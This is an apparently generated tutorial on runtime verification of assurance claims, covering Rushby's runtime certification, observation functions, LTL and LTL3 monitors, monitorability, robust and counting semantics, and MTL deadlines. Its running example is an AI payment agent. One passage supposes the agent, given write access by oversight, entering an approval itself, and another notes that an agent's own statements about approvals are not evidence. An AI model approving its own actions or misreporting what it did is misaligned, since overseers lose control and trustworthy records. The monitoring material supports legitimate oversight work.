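# Formal languages for assurance claims that a runtime monitor can check

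## What a monitor needs in order to check an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a statement that a system has some property, for example that a payment service releases no money without approval. Engineers have traditionally supported such claims with tests, reviews and analyses finished before the system goes into use. Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, continues the checking while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's events and evaluates a formula on them. The formula expresses the claim, or one clause of it, in a language with an exact meaning. Temporal logics deal with the order of events and, in some versions, with deadlines. Other languages handle particular people and objects, running averages, comparisons between executions, or probabilities. A claim that is easy to write in one language can be impossible to write in another, and more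 expressive languages usually require more work from the monitor.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Many claims worth monitoring come from an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes its three parts. The claims specify which adverse consequences to consider and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence consists of the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claims.

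Suppose a company uses an AI agent to make its outgoing payments. The agent reads payment requests, asks a member of staff for approval and releases the money. One claim in the company's assurance case is that no payment goes out before an approval. The evidence might be a code review of the release function and a batch of test payments. The argument is that all money leaves through this function, and that the function checks for an approval first. Without the argument, it is hard to see what the test payments are for. Rushby makes roughly this complaint about certification by standards. The aviation software standard DO-178B requires very thorough test coverage but leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit, so it is unclear whether the tests should show adequate testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

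Assurance cases began in Britain as "safety cases", after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters. The broader term "assurance case" also covers security and dependability. AI developers have since adopted the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. One reason, according to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), is that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and changes that people manage, and AI-driven systems undermine all three assumptions. If a company swaps the model behind its payment agent in April, its test payments from March are evidence about a different agent, but a monitor keeps producing evidence about whichever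 agent is running. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists operational and field data among the families of evidence for an AI safety case, and a monitor's output belongs in that family.

### The claim as a theorem

Rushby's paper also contains a proposal about the form of the argument. Some advocates of assurance cases had taken their model of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who attached to each conclusion an adverb of strength such as "presumably" or "possibly". Rushby thinks this suits ethics and aesthetics better than certification. Doubts about an aircraft are doubts about facts, and an adverb in the conclusion shuts out theorem provers and model checkers, which have no use for "presumably". He would rather move the doubt to the front of the argument, as explicit assumptions, and write the case as theorems of the form

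A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is a description of the system or its design, R is the requirement or claim, and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions under which S satisfies R. The turnstile ⊢ means that one can derive the right side from the left.

For the payment service, R is "no payment goes out before an approval". S describes the release function, which looks the payment up in a table of approvals and pays only if it finds an entry. R follows from S and two assumptions. A₁ is that every payment leaves through the release function, and A₂ is that only members of staff write to the table. Suppose an oversight gives the agent write access to the table, and the agent enters an approval itself. The theorem is still valid, but it no longer applies to this service because A₂ is false.

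Once A₂ is written down, engineers can support it with a separate argument, or work out what would make it false and with what consequences. They can also check it while the system runs, which is how assurance cases connect to monitoring. A monitor for A₂ checks which account made each new entry in the table. A monitor for A₁ compares the bank's list of outgoing transfers with the calls to the release function.

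An alarm from such a monitor need not mean that the claim has failed, since the assumption may not matter in the current situation. Rushby therefore allows for responses ranging from a log entry to immediate recovery. Some assumptions also cannot be checked by a monitor. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth went through a series of wild excursions because its air data unit had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while the restart algorithm assumed at most one. To check that assumption in flight, a monitor would have had to detect which accelerometers were faulty, which engineers often cannot do.

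Rushby also wants to monitor the claims themselves, particularly those high up in the assurance case. His example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge could not put its commands on the data bus, so the pumps never received them. A monitor that checked these computers against their low-level requirements would not have raised an alarm, because faulty requirements caused the problem, but a monitor for the claim "the fuel pumps activate at least once per hour" would have.

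Researchers disagree about how much of a case can be a theorem, and Rushby's own position has changed. Takeyama and Kinoshita (2012), in *Assurance Case as a Proof in a Theory*, treated an entire case as a formal theory together with a proof in it, written in the proof language Agda. In lecture slides, Rushby (2017) held that an assurance case cannot expect to prove its claim, because people's knowledge of the world and of the system is incomplete, their tools may be flawed, and the evidence can at best strongly suggest that the top claim is true. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, likewise leave it to human judgement to check the evidence, the assumptions and the reasoning steps. The 2008 proposal is still largely sound for monitoring, because a single step of a case can be a theorem, and its list of assumptions is useful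 even where the top claim rests on judgement. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) builds on the same idea with a framework that attaches assumption monitors to individual nodes of the argument.

### Two senses of "machine-readable"

When people call an assurance case machine-readable, they often mean that a program can read the file, identify the claims and the evidence for each, and report any claim that has no support. But the claims are still English sentences, so the program cannot tell whether a log contradicts them. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) observes that notations such as GSN, a widely used diagram language for assurance cases, leave the logic of the claims to the analyst.

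A claim is machine-readable in a stronger sense when it is a formula that a program can evaluate. The approval claim could be written as "for every position i in the log at which *released* is true, there is an earlier position j at which *approved* is true." Given the log, a few lines of code can check whether this holds. *A Taxonomy for Classifying Runtime Verification Tools*, by Falcone, Krstić and colleagues, distinguishes properties from specifications. A property divides all possible traces into classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable ones. A specification, which is what one writes in a runtime verification language, is a concrete description of that property in a well-defined formalism.

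### From the system to a verdict

A trace is the sequence of events or measurements recorded from one execution. For example, a trace from the payment service could be "request 17, approve 17, release 17", where 17 is the payment number. For AI agents, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines an event as a tuple of an identifier, the source that reported it, its kind, a timestamp and a set of data. It orders events by delivery rather than by timestamp, so "before" in a claim means "delivered before". If the approval message is delayed in a queue and reaches the monitor after the release message, the monitor finds a violation even though the timestamps show that the approval came first.

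Formulas consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about an event or state, such as *approved* and *released*. Somebody has to decide what makes each predicate true. Ferrando warns against treating an AI model's statement that an action is approved as evidence of approval, a tempting mistake because agents write fluent text about their own actions. The predicate *approved* should depend on a record from the approval system.

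A monitor sees a system through an observation function, which maps what happens in the system to what the monitor sees. Bollig (2026) uses the simplest version in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, where the monitor sees some predicates of every event but not the others. If the predicate for "an error occurred" is hidden, a step with an error can look exactly like a step without one. In practice, the observation function is the mechanism engineers have built to extract events, whether existing logs, extra code in the program, or a wrapper that intercepts library calls. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) point out in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* that this mechanism also determines how far the monitor can rely on the order of events.

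Ferrando gives an exact condition for when an observation function keeps enough. Let b(τ) be the correct answer to the monitor's question after trace τ, and let H be the set of traces that can occur. The observation function obs is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

A monitor that always answers correctly from its view exists exactly when all traces that produce the same view need the same answer. If two traces produce the same view but need different answers, no function of the view can give both. Otherwise, one can define the answer for a view as the answer for any trace that produces it, because the answer is the same whichever trace one picks.

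If the logging code drops payment numbers, the traces "approve 17, release 17" and "approve 17, release 18" both reach the monitor as "approve, release". The monitor can still check that some approval came before the release, but it can't tell whether the approval was for the same payment, however expressive its language. Filtering also distorts counts. If the logging code leaves out small payments, a claim about "the last 1,000 payments" covers a longer period than its author intended.

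*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study that replayed recorded agent behaviour from existing security benchmarks through a runtime verification engine. The recordings largely lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so rules about the order of events only tested whether an action was of a risky type. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

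*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". Ferrando describes it as a set of states, a starting state, a function that takes the current state and the next observation to a new state, and a function that gives the verdict for each state, if there is one. Three states are enough for the approval formula.

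| State | How the monitor gets there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | it starts here | inconclusive |
| satisfied | an approval arrives while it is waiting | true |
| violated | a release arrives while it is waiting | false |

Once the monitor enters either of the last two states, it stays there. While it waits, its verdict must be "inconclusive", because the next event could satisfy or violate the formula. On the trace "request 17, approve 17, release 17" it outputs inconclusive, then true, then true again. It could shut down after the approval, which exposes a weakness in the formula that was not obvious from the English sentence. A single approval covers every later release for as long as the service exists. In other languages, a verdict may be a number, or an interval with a confidence level, which is the probability that a statistical procedure yields an interval containing the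 true value.

### One execution or all of them

Model checking is a harder problem than monitoring. Given a model M of the system and a property φ, a model checker determines whether every computation of M satisfies φ before the system runs. Leucker and Schallhart describe the difference in terms of formal languages, where a language is a set of words and an execution is a word. Model checking is language inclusion, which means determining whether the set that φ allows contains every run of M. Monitoring is the word problem, which means determining whether one given execution belongs to the set. If nondeterministic finite automata describe the sets, inclusion is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. The word problem is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. The model can also be very large, since a program with 30 independent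 yes-or-no variables can have 2³⁰ states, more than a billion, and a model checker may have to build most of them.

For the payment agent, the obstacle comes earlier, because nobody has a precise model of a large language model (LLM) to give the checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls whole-system static verification currently impractical for pipelines that contain an LLM. A monitor doesn't need such a model, because it can treat the agent as a black box and read only the events. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) notes that monitoring gives up completeness in exchange, since a monitor observes only some executions, and usually only the beginning of each. The company can therefore infer little from a month without violations about how the agent would handle a kind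 of request that nobody has sent yet.

A verdict of false may also come after the money has gone. Ferrando addresses this by placing the monitor at a point where the software holds the payment until the verdict arrives. This works only for payments that pass through that point.

The two methods combine well. A model checker can prove a claim under assumptions about the environment, and Ahrendt and colleagues recommend monitors that raise an alarm when one of those assumptions fails. Rushby divides the work in the same way, with the model checker on the right of his list of assumptions and the monitor on the left.

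### Seven clauses and what they demand

The company's full claim about its payment service has seven clauses.

1. The service releases no payment before an approval.
2. The service answers every fraud alert within 5 minutes, and its total exposure, the sum of all payments released but not yet settled, stays below €50,000.
3. The approval is for the same payment and comes from someone other than the person who requested it.
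4. Wrongly blocked payments make up less than 2% of the last 1,000 payments.
5. Two customers who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, get the same decision.
6. The chance that a payment ends in a wrongful release is at most 1 in 10,000.
7. Approval rates do not differ between groups of customers.

A language can express some of these clauses and not others, depending on what it can refer to. Clause 1 needs only the order of events. Clause 2 also needs clock time and an amount in euros. Clause 3 needs data, because the formula has to match the payment number in one event with the number in another and compare two people. Falcone and colleagues use several of these distinctions in their classification of 60 monitoring tools: whether events carry data or are only names, whether time is physical or only an order, and whether formulas refer to the past or the future.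 Clause 4 needs counting. *SoK* notes that temporal logic over yes-or-no facts about the past has no numeric aggregation, so a rate over a moving window needs either an awkward encoding or another language.

Clause 5 cannot be checked from a single trace. The log records the decision a customer got but not the one the same customer would have got with a different value of the attribute, so a monitor must compare at least two executions. Clause 6 concerns a probability, which no log records as an event. If the true chance of a wrongful release were 2 in 10,000, twice the limit, the service would still process 10,000 independent payments without a wrongful release about 14% of the time. Clause 7 also concerns probabilities, but the log contains approvals and refusals for each group, so a monitor can estimate the rates and the uncertainty of those estimates.

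A verdict is therefore stronger evidence for some clauses than for others. "False" on clause 1 means that the trace contains a release without any earlier approval, which someone can inspect. A verdict on clause 7 depends on a sample, and on whether next month's customers resemble this month's. The percentage in clause 4 is always a little out of date, because nobody knows that a block was wrongful until someone has reviewed it.

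A monitor also needs memory and time. Leucker and Schallhart observe that the effort of generating a monitor matters little, because engineers usually do it once, but the monitor runs alongside the system and should disturb it as little as possible. A method that searches backwards through the trace is therefore a poor choice, because it may have to store the whole trace. The three-state monitor for clause 1 needs two bits, regardless of the number of payments. A monitor for clause 4 needs only a 1,000-bit buffer and a counter, provided that the reviews arrive promptly. A monitor for clause 3 must store the requester and approvals of every open payment, so its memory grows without limit if the service never closes old requests.

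## Linear temporal logic and verdicts on unfinished executions

Claims about the order of events, such as clause 1 (no release before an approval), are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL extends the logic of "and", "or" and "not" with operators that refer to later or earlier positions in a trace. Its formulas describe infinite traces, because a service like this one has no planned last event. A monitor only ever has a finite beginning of such a trace, which causes most of the difficulties in this section.

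### Operators for the future and the past

An LTL formula is either a predicate, such as *approved*, or is built from smaller formulas using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and the temporal operators below. Each formula is true or false at each position i of an infinite trace, and a trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1.

| Formula | Name | True at position i if |
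|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true from i up to j − 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at some j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ is true at every j ≥ i |
| Y φ | previously | i > 1 and φ is true at i − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some j ≤ i, and φ is true from j + 1 up to i |
| P φ | once | φ is true at some j ≤ i |
| H φ | so far always | φ is true at every j ≤ i |

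Some of these are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ is short for ¬F¬φ, and P and H are defined from S in the same way. Bollig uses only two temporal operators, versions of until and since that ignore the present position. "Next φ" is then written as "false until φ". No position satisfies "false", so none can lie between the present position and the one where φ is true.

In this notation clause 1 is

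G(released → P approved).

At every position, if the event is a release, an approval has occurred at that position or earlier. The part inside the G is a past-time formula: it refers only to the present and earlier events, so a monitor can compute its value as soon as an event arrives.

### One bit per subformula

The monitor does not have to search the log for the approval. The value of a past operator at position i follows from the values of its parts at i and its own value at i − 1:

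- P φ is true at i if φ is true at i, or P φ was true at i − 1.
- φ S ψ is true at i if ψ is true at i, or φ is true at i and φ S ψ was true at i − 1.
- Y φ is true at i if φ was true at i − 1.

The monitor stores one bit for each subformula, initially 0. When an event arrives, it recomputes the bits from the innermost subformula outwards and can then discard the event. Memory and time per event depend on the length of the formula, not the trace. Bollig's construction for past operators uses the same kind of bit, a flag that switches to 1 after the first occurrence of φ and stays there.

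The table below shows a run on four events. It also contains a stricter formula, released → Y(¬released S approved), which allows a release only if no other release has occurred since the last approval.

| Subformula | request | approve | release | release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| released | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P approved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **released → P approved** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
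| ¬released S approved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y(¬released S approved) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **released → Y(¬released S approved)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Clause 1 accepts the second release, which is the weakness noted earlier. The stricter formula catches that release, but it also raises a false alarm on "approve, approve, release, release", where there are as many approvals as releases. It cannot tie an approval to a particular payment either, because its predicates don't include payment numbers.

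### Three verdicts for a finite trace

Some claims concern the future. "The service answers every fraud alert" becomes G(alert → F answered), and at the moment of the alert the answer has not happened yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a three-valued semantics for this situation, called LTL₃. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
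- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

Verdicts of true and false are final, because any continuation of a longer trace is also a continuation of the shorter one.

In LTL₃, one cannot compute the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before any event has arrived, F a and F ¬a are both inconclusive, but F a ∨ F ¬a is true, since the first event will either have a or lack it. F b and F ¬c are also both inconclusive, but F b ∨ F ¬c is inconclusive too, so no truth table for "or" can give both results. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL₃ could have no inductive semantics, that is, one that defines a formula's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

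In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) show that this conclusion holds only if the meaning of a formula is a truth value. They instead give each formula two sets of finite and infinite traces, one containing every trace that is enough to establish the formula and the other containing every trace that is enough to refute it. A finite trace is a definitive prefix of a set if all its infinite continuations are in the set. The establishing set of a disjunction is the union of the establishing sets of its two parts, plus all definitive prefixes of that union. The establishing set of F a ∨ F ¬a therefore includes the empty trace, because the union contains every infinite trace, but that of F b ∨ F ¬c does not, because its union leaves out the infinite traces in which b never holds and c always does.

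Amjad and colleagues also prove in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the infinite traces in these sets are the ones ordinary LTL assigns to the formula, and that these infinite traces determine the finite ones. LTL₃ is thus another presentation of ordinary LTL, and "inconclusive" marks a missing verdict rather than a third kind of truth. This is convenient for an assurance case because a claim keeps its meaning when an engineer moves it from a model checker to a monitor.

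### Building the monitor

The definition of LTL₃ quantifies over infinitely many continuations, so a monitor cannot apply it directly. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the standard construction, devised by Bauer and colleagues, which turns the formula into a finite-state machine before the service starts. The example here is Clause 1, rewritten with future operators as (¬released U approved) ∨ G ¬released, where each event is assumed to be a request, an approval or a release.

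The construction begins with two Büchi automata, one for the formula and one for its negation. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the formula starts in the state "waiting", which loops on requests and has no transition for a release. An approval leads from "waiting" to the state "approved", which loops on every event. Both states are accepting. The automaton for the negation also starts in a waiting state, but there a release leads to a state "violated" and an approval has no transition. Only "violated" is accepting, because waiting forever does not break the claim.

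The next step is an emptiness test on each state, which checks whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace starting from that state. In this example every state passes, including the waiting state of the negation, from which a release could still follow. The states that pass become the final states of an ordinary automaton for finite traces. The automaton built from the formula then accepts the finite traces that can still be extended to satisfy the claim, and the one built from the negation accepts those that can still be extended to violate it.

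In general an automaton may have several possible runs on the same trace, so the construction makes both deterministic. Each state of the new automaton is the set of states that the old one could be in. If no run is left, the set is empty and not final. The last step is the product, a machine that runs both automata side by side and reads off the verdict:

| After | Can the claim still hold? | Can it still fail? | Verdict |
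|---|---|---|---|
| requests only | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| an approval, with no release before it | yes | no | true |
| a release, with no approval before it | no | yes | false |

This is the three-state monitor for the approval formula that appeared earlier.

Most formulas in practice give small machines, but in the worst case, translating a formula of length n into a Büchi automaton can take exponentially many states, and making the result deterministic can add a second exponential, for a bound of 2 to the power 2^O(n). At run time the monitor only looks up one transition per event, but storing its current state may take exponentially many bits. The past-time algorithm needs only n bits, but it gives slightly less information. For example, G ¬Y a forbids any event after an a. An LTL₃ monitor gives the verdict false as soon as it sees the a, because another event is certain to come,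 whereas the past-time algorithm waits for that event.

Formula progression avoids building the machine in advance. The monitor keeps a formula in memory and rewrites it after each event into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. After an unanswered alert, G(alert → F answered) becomes F answered ∧ G(alert → F answered), and an answer restores the original formula. Amjad and colleagues prove that this method agrees with LTL₃, provided that the program detects every formula that is always true or always false. Quick simplifiers miss some of these formulas. For example, X a ∨ X ¬a is always true, but a simplifier that works on one moment at a time detects this only after another event. The formula also grows exponentially in pathological cases.

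### Which formulas can get a verdict

Whether a monitor will ever output true or false depends on the kind of property. Three definitions matter.

- A formula is a **safety property** if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Such a prefix is a bad prefix.
- It is a **co-safety property** if every infinite trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix that no continuation can spoil, a good prefix.
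- It is **monitorable** if every finite trace has some finite continuation that is a good or a bad prefix.

Bollig classifies the following formulas among others; the examples from the payment service are added.

| Formula | Example | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | every event has a log entry | yes | no | yes |
| F p | an auditor visits at some point | no | yes | yes |
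| p U r | the account stays frozen until a review, and the review takes place | no | yes | yes |
| F p ∨ G r | a review takes place at some point, or the account stays frozen forever | no | no | yes |
| G F p | there is always another audit to come | no | no | no |

The formula F p ∨ G r, which says that a review eventually happens or the account stays frozen forever, is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. It is not a safety property because a trace where someone unfreezes the account and no review ever happens violates the formula, although a review could still come at any moment. It is not a co-safety property because a trace where the account stays frozen forever without a review satisfies the formula, although at any moment someone could still unfreeze the account without a review ever happening. The formula is still monitorable, since a review at any time makes it permanently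 true.

No finite trace is enough to decide G F p. Any finite trace u can continue with p true at every later position, which satisfies the formula, or with p false at every later position, which violates it, so the verdict on u is inconclusive. The same argument applies to G(alert → F answered), because u can continue with answers forever or with unanswered alerts forever. For such a formula, every reachable state of the product in the construction above outputs "inconclusive", so the machine shrinks to a single state.

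A formula can be monitorable even if its monitor can never output false, as with F p and F p ∨ G r. Someone who wants an alarm when a claim fails needs a formula with at least one bad prefix. Amjad and colleagues call such formulas "bad monitorable", and every safety property qualifies.

Some formulas that are not monitorable still give verdicts on some traces. For example, X b ∨ G F a is true as soon as the second event has b. If the second event does not have b, only G F a remains and no verdict can follow. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix after which no verdict is possible "ugly". Ferrando and Cardoso argue that engineers should still use such formulas, with a monitor that stops when it can no longer reach a verdict. Building one only requires checking which states of the monitor's state machine can still lead to a verdict of true or false. When the monitor enters any other state, it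 reports this and frees its memory, which is useful on a small device such as the inspection rover in their example.

Conjunctions, disjunctions and negations of monitorable formulas are also monitorable, so an engineer can check the clauses of a claim one at a time. This does not work for formulas that merely have a chance of a verdict. For example, G F b ∨ X a and G F b ∨ X ¬a both have a chance, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F b, which has none. Checking whether a formula is monitorable can itself take a lot of computation. Bollig reports that the problem is PSPACE-hard, with a known upper bound of exponential space for formulas with future operators only.

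### Can monitoring ensure only safety properties?

Rushby, whose proposal for runtime certification appeared in the previous section, holds that monitoring can ensure only safety properties. This is too strict if "ensure" means "give a definite verdict". A monitor can confirm a co-safety property, and it can catch some violations of formulas that are not safety properties. For example, a single event without p is a bad prefix for G p ∧ F r.

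If "ensure" means "guarantee that the whole execution satisfies the claim", the statement is much closer to the truth. Stopping every event that would complete a bad prefix is sufficient for a safety property, because an infinite trace without a bad prefix satisfies the formula. It does nothing for F p, which has no bad prefixes, because something has to make p happen. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) restrict their method to safety properties for this reason. They argue that guaranteeing that a desired event eventually occurs is essentially the controller design problem that runtime assurance is meant to avoid.

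Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, which no finite trace can refute. Amjad and colleagues prove this again using definitive prefixes. The mixed claim "the account stays frozen until a review, and the review takes place" therefore splits into "no unfreezing before a review", which a monitor can enforce, and "a review takes place", which needs another argument in the assurance case.

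A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. By the time it detects that a vehicle is about to break a rule, the vehicle may be moving too fast to avoid it. Abate and colleagues therefore simulate the actions that an untrusted controller proposes, and accept them only if they lead back to a region where a simpler backup controller can keep the system safe. If the actions fail this check, the system follows the last recovery plan that passed and then hands over to the backup. This requires a model of how the system responds, which the payment company does not have for its agent. The company can still hold back the release of a payment, because the payment has no effect while it waits.

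### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The company could change the claim instead. Bollig defines a bounded version of "eventually", for a fixed number of steps D:

F≤D φ = φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ ∨ … ∨ Xᴰ φ

With D = 5, the alert claim becomes G(alert → F≤5 answered). A prefix is now bad if it contains an alert that is not answered at that event or at any of the next five. Every execution that violates the formula has such a prefix, so the claim is now a safety property. G F p likewise becomes G F≤D p, which requires an audit at least once in every D + 1 events.

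Somebody has to choose the deadline D, and an answer that arrives one event late counts as a violation even though the original claim would have allowed it. For most assurance claims that is an improvement, since the original would also have allowed an answer after three years. D is also measured in events, and a deadline in minutes needs a language with a clock. Five events might take a second at noon and two hours at night, and if the log stops, the monitor never reaches the fifth.

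The alert claim is also a safety property that a monitor cannot enforce by blocking events, because holding back the sixth event does not answer the alert. The monitor can detect the missed deadline or warn a member of staff after the fourth event, but someone or something else has to answer the alert.

### How common are undecidable verdicts?

Formulas without a deadline are common in written requirements. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites experiments by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart on 97 formulas from a collection of frequent specification patterns. It reports that the LTL₃ monitor answers "inconclusive" on every finite trace for 43 of them. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) reports from the same experiments that 44% of the formulas (43 of 97, rounded) are not monitorable.

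These descriptions are not equivalent. A non-monitorable formula has at least one prefix after which no verdict can follow, but it may still get a verdict on other traces, as X b ∨ G F a does. The weaker description is more credible because it matches the definition of monitorability that Bauer and colleagues use, and because Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiments. So 43 of the 97 formulas can leave a monitor permanently without a verdict, and some unknown number of those 43 always do. The share of non-monitorable claims in a real assurance case may differ, because the 97 formulas represent typical patterns, not a sample of any company's requirements.

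### More truth values, or a forecast

Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider introduced and Mascle and colleagues adapted to monitoring, keeps the syntax of LTL but replaces true and false with five values. For "always p" they are:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p is always true |
| 0111 | p fails at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p is true infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
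| 0001 | p is true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p is never true |

The four bits are the truth values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p. A robust monitor gives an LTL₃ verdict on each. Suppose p means "the event has a log entry", and the first event of the year lacks one. An LTL₃ monitor for G p outputs false, and its verdict stays the same for the rest of the year. The robust monitor sets the first bit to 0 immediately and the fourth to 1 once an event has an entry. The middle two bits remain undecided, because no finite trace can show whether the failures will stop.

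All the formulas from the experiments by Bauer and colleagues are monitorable in the robust sense, and the monitor is still at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But a formula can count as monitorable even when its verdict is uninformative. For "every alert eventually gets an answer", the fourth bit is 1 if the condition "alert → F answered" is true at one or more positions. The condition is true at any event that is not an alert, so a single payment request sets the bit to 1. The other three bits stay undecided on every finite trace, by the same argument as for G F p, so the company learns nothing about its alerts. Robust LTL is more useful for claims like G p, where it distinguishes a single lapse from a complete failure. Its drawback is that readers of the assurance case must interpret a string of four symbols instead of one verdict.

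Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, use the trace so far to predict the verdict when it is still open. They consider "every request eventually gets a grant" on two traces of seven cycles. In both, a request at cycle 1 is granted at cycle 3. In the first, a request at cycle 4 is still waiting at the end. In the second, the request at cycle 4 is granted at cycle 6, and a new request arrives at cycle 7. LTL₃ gives "inconclusive" for both, although only the first looks suspicious, because its pending request has already waited longer than the earlier one did.

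The counting semantics gives each subformula two numbers at each position, the fewest steps after which one could witness its satisfaction and the fewest after which one could witness its violation. Special symbols stand for "only after infinitely many steps" and "never". For F grant at cycle 1, satisfaction takes two steps and violation is impossible. For the request still open from cycle 4, satisfaction would take at least four steps from the request. This exceeds the longest wait seen so far, so the verdict is "presumably false". For the request at cycle 7, one step might be enough, so the verdict is "presumably true".

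Evaluating Bartocci and colleagues' semantics takes polynomial time, whereas the corresponding problem for LTL₃ is PSPACE-complete. However, their semantics cannot recognise formulas that are true for purely logical reasons, so even p ∨ ¬p is undecided before the first event. A greater weakness is that a "presumably" verdict is a forecast, which later events can overturn. The forecast assumes that the service will behave as it has in the past, so a payment service that has always taken a week to answer alerts gets "presumably true" for an alert that is six days old. Staff can use the forecast to decide which open alerts to look at first, but it is weak evidence that the claim holds. Fischer attaches a confidence score to such verdicts, assuming that the system is a finite Markov chain.

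### What LTL cannot express

Suppose the company promises that an auditor examines every second payment, starting with the first, and may examine others as well. Let each event be a payment and let p mean "examined". A natural formalization, p ∧ G(p → XX p), is too strong. It requires the auditor to examine the first payment and, whenever she examines one, to examine the one two places later as well. If she examines payment 2, she must therefore also examine payments 4, 6 and all later even-numbered ones.

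No other LTL formula works either. Let Tᵢ be the trace in which p is true at the first i positions, false once, and then true forever. The gap is at position i + 1, so the promise holds on Tᵢ exactly when i is odd. But a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every Tᵢ with i > n, which follows by induction on the structure of the formula. Single predicates have the same value on all these traces because the traces all begin with p, and "not" and "and" preserve this agreement. For X φ, dropping the first event turns Tᵢ into Tᵢ₋₁ and leaves a formula with one fewer "next". For φ U ψ, compare Tᵢ₊₁ with Tᵢ, on which φ and ψ already have the same values. If ψ is true, the until formula is true on both traces. If φ and ψ are both false, it is false on both. If only φ is true, the value of the until formula on Tᵢ₊₁ is its value after dropping the first event, which leaves Tᵢ.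 The formula therefore has the same value on Tₙ₊₁ and Tₙ₊₂, although the promise holds on only one of them. Past operators can make formulas shorter but add no new properties of whole traces.

A monitor for the promise is nevertheless trivial. It needs one bit to remember whether the current payment is odd-numbered or even-numbered, and it outputs false at the first odd-numbered payment without an examination. The promise is a safety property, and a regular expression can easily describe it as a sequence of pairs, each an examined payment followed by any payment. Regular expressions and finite automata can count modulo 2 or any other fixed number, which LTL cannot. PSL, a specification language from hardware design, combines the operators of LTL with regular expressions. According to Bollig, Pnueli and Zaks introduced the notion of monitorability for PSL.

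The LTL₃ construction also works for these languages, since every step after the first operates on automata. To negate an LTL formula, one puts ¬ in front of it and translates again, but negating a Büchi automaton requires constructing its complement, which can be exponentially larger. This growth does not occur if the specification is a deterministic automaton over finite traces, as in the audit example.

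The false alarm on "approve, approve, release, release" has a different cause. The intended rule is that releases must never outnumber approvals so far. A monitor for this rule must track the number of unused approvals, which has no upper limit. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so no LTL formula or regular expression can express the rule.

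## Metric and signal temporal logic for deadlines and measured quantities

The bounded formula G(alert → F≤5 answered) requires a fraud alert to be answered within five events, but Clause 2 sets the limit at five minutes and also limits an amount of money. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds to LTL, so it can express the deadline. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends MTL to measured quantities, such as the service's exposure, which is the total value of payments it has released that have not yet settled.

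### Deadlines in minutes

In MTL every event has a timestamp, and each temporal operator can have a time interval. F[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ is true at some time from t + a to t + b. G[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true throughout that period. For φ U[a,b] ψ, ψ has to become true within the period, and φ has to be true from t until then. With time in minutes, the first half of clause 2 is

G(alert → F[0,5] answered).

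The outer G has no interval because the rule applies for as long as the service exists.

A monitor for this formula needs to store only the timestamp of the oldest unanswered alert. Any answer clears the timestamp, whichever alert the answer was for, and if five minutes pass without an answer, the verdict is false. The monitor also needs its own timer, because if it runs only when an event arrives and the whole service crashes just after an alert, it never reports the missed deadline.

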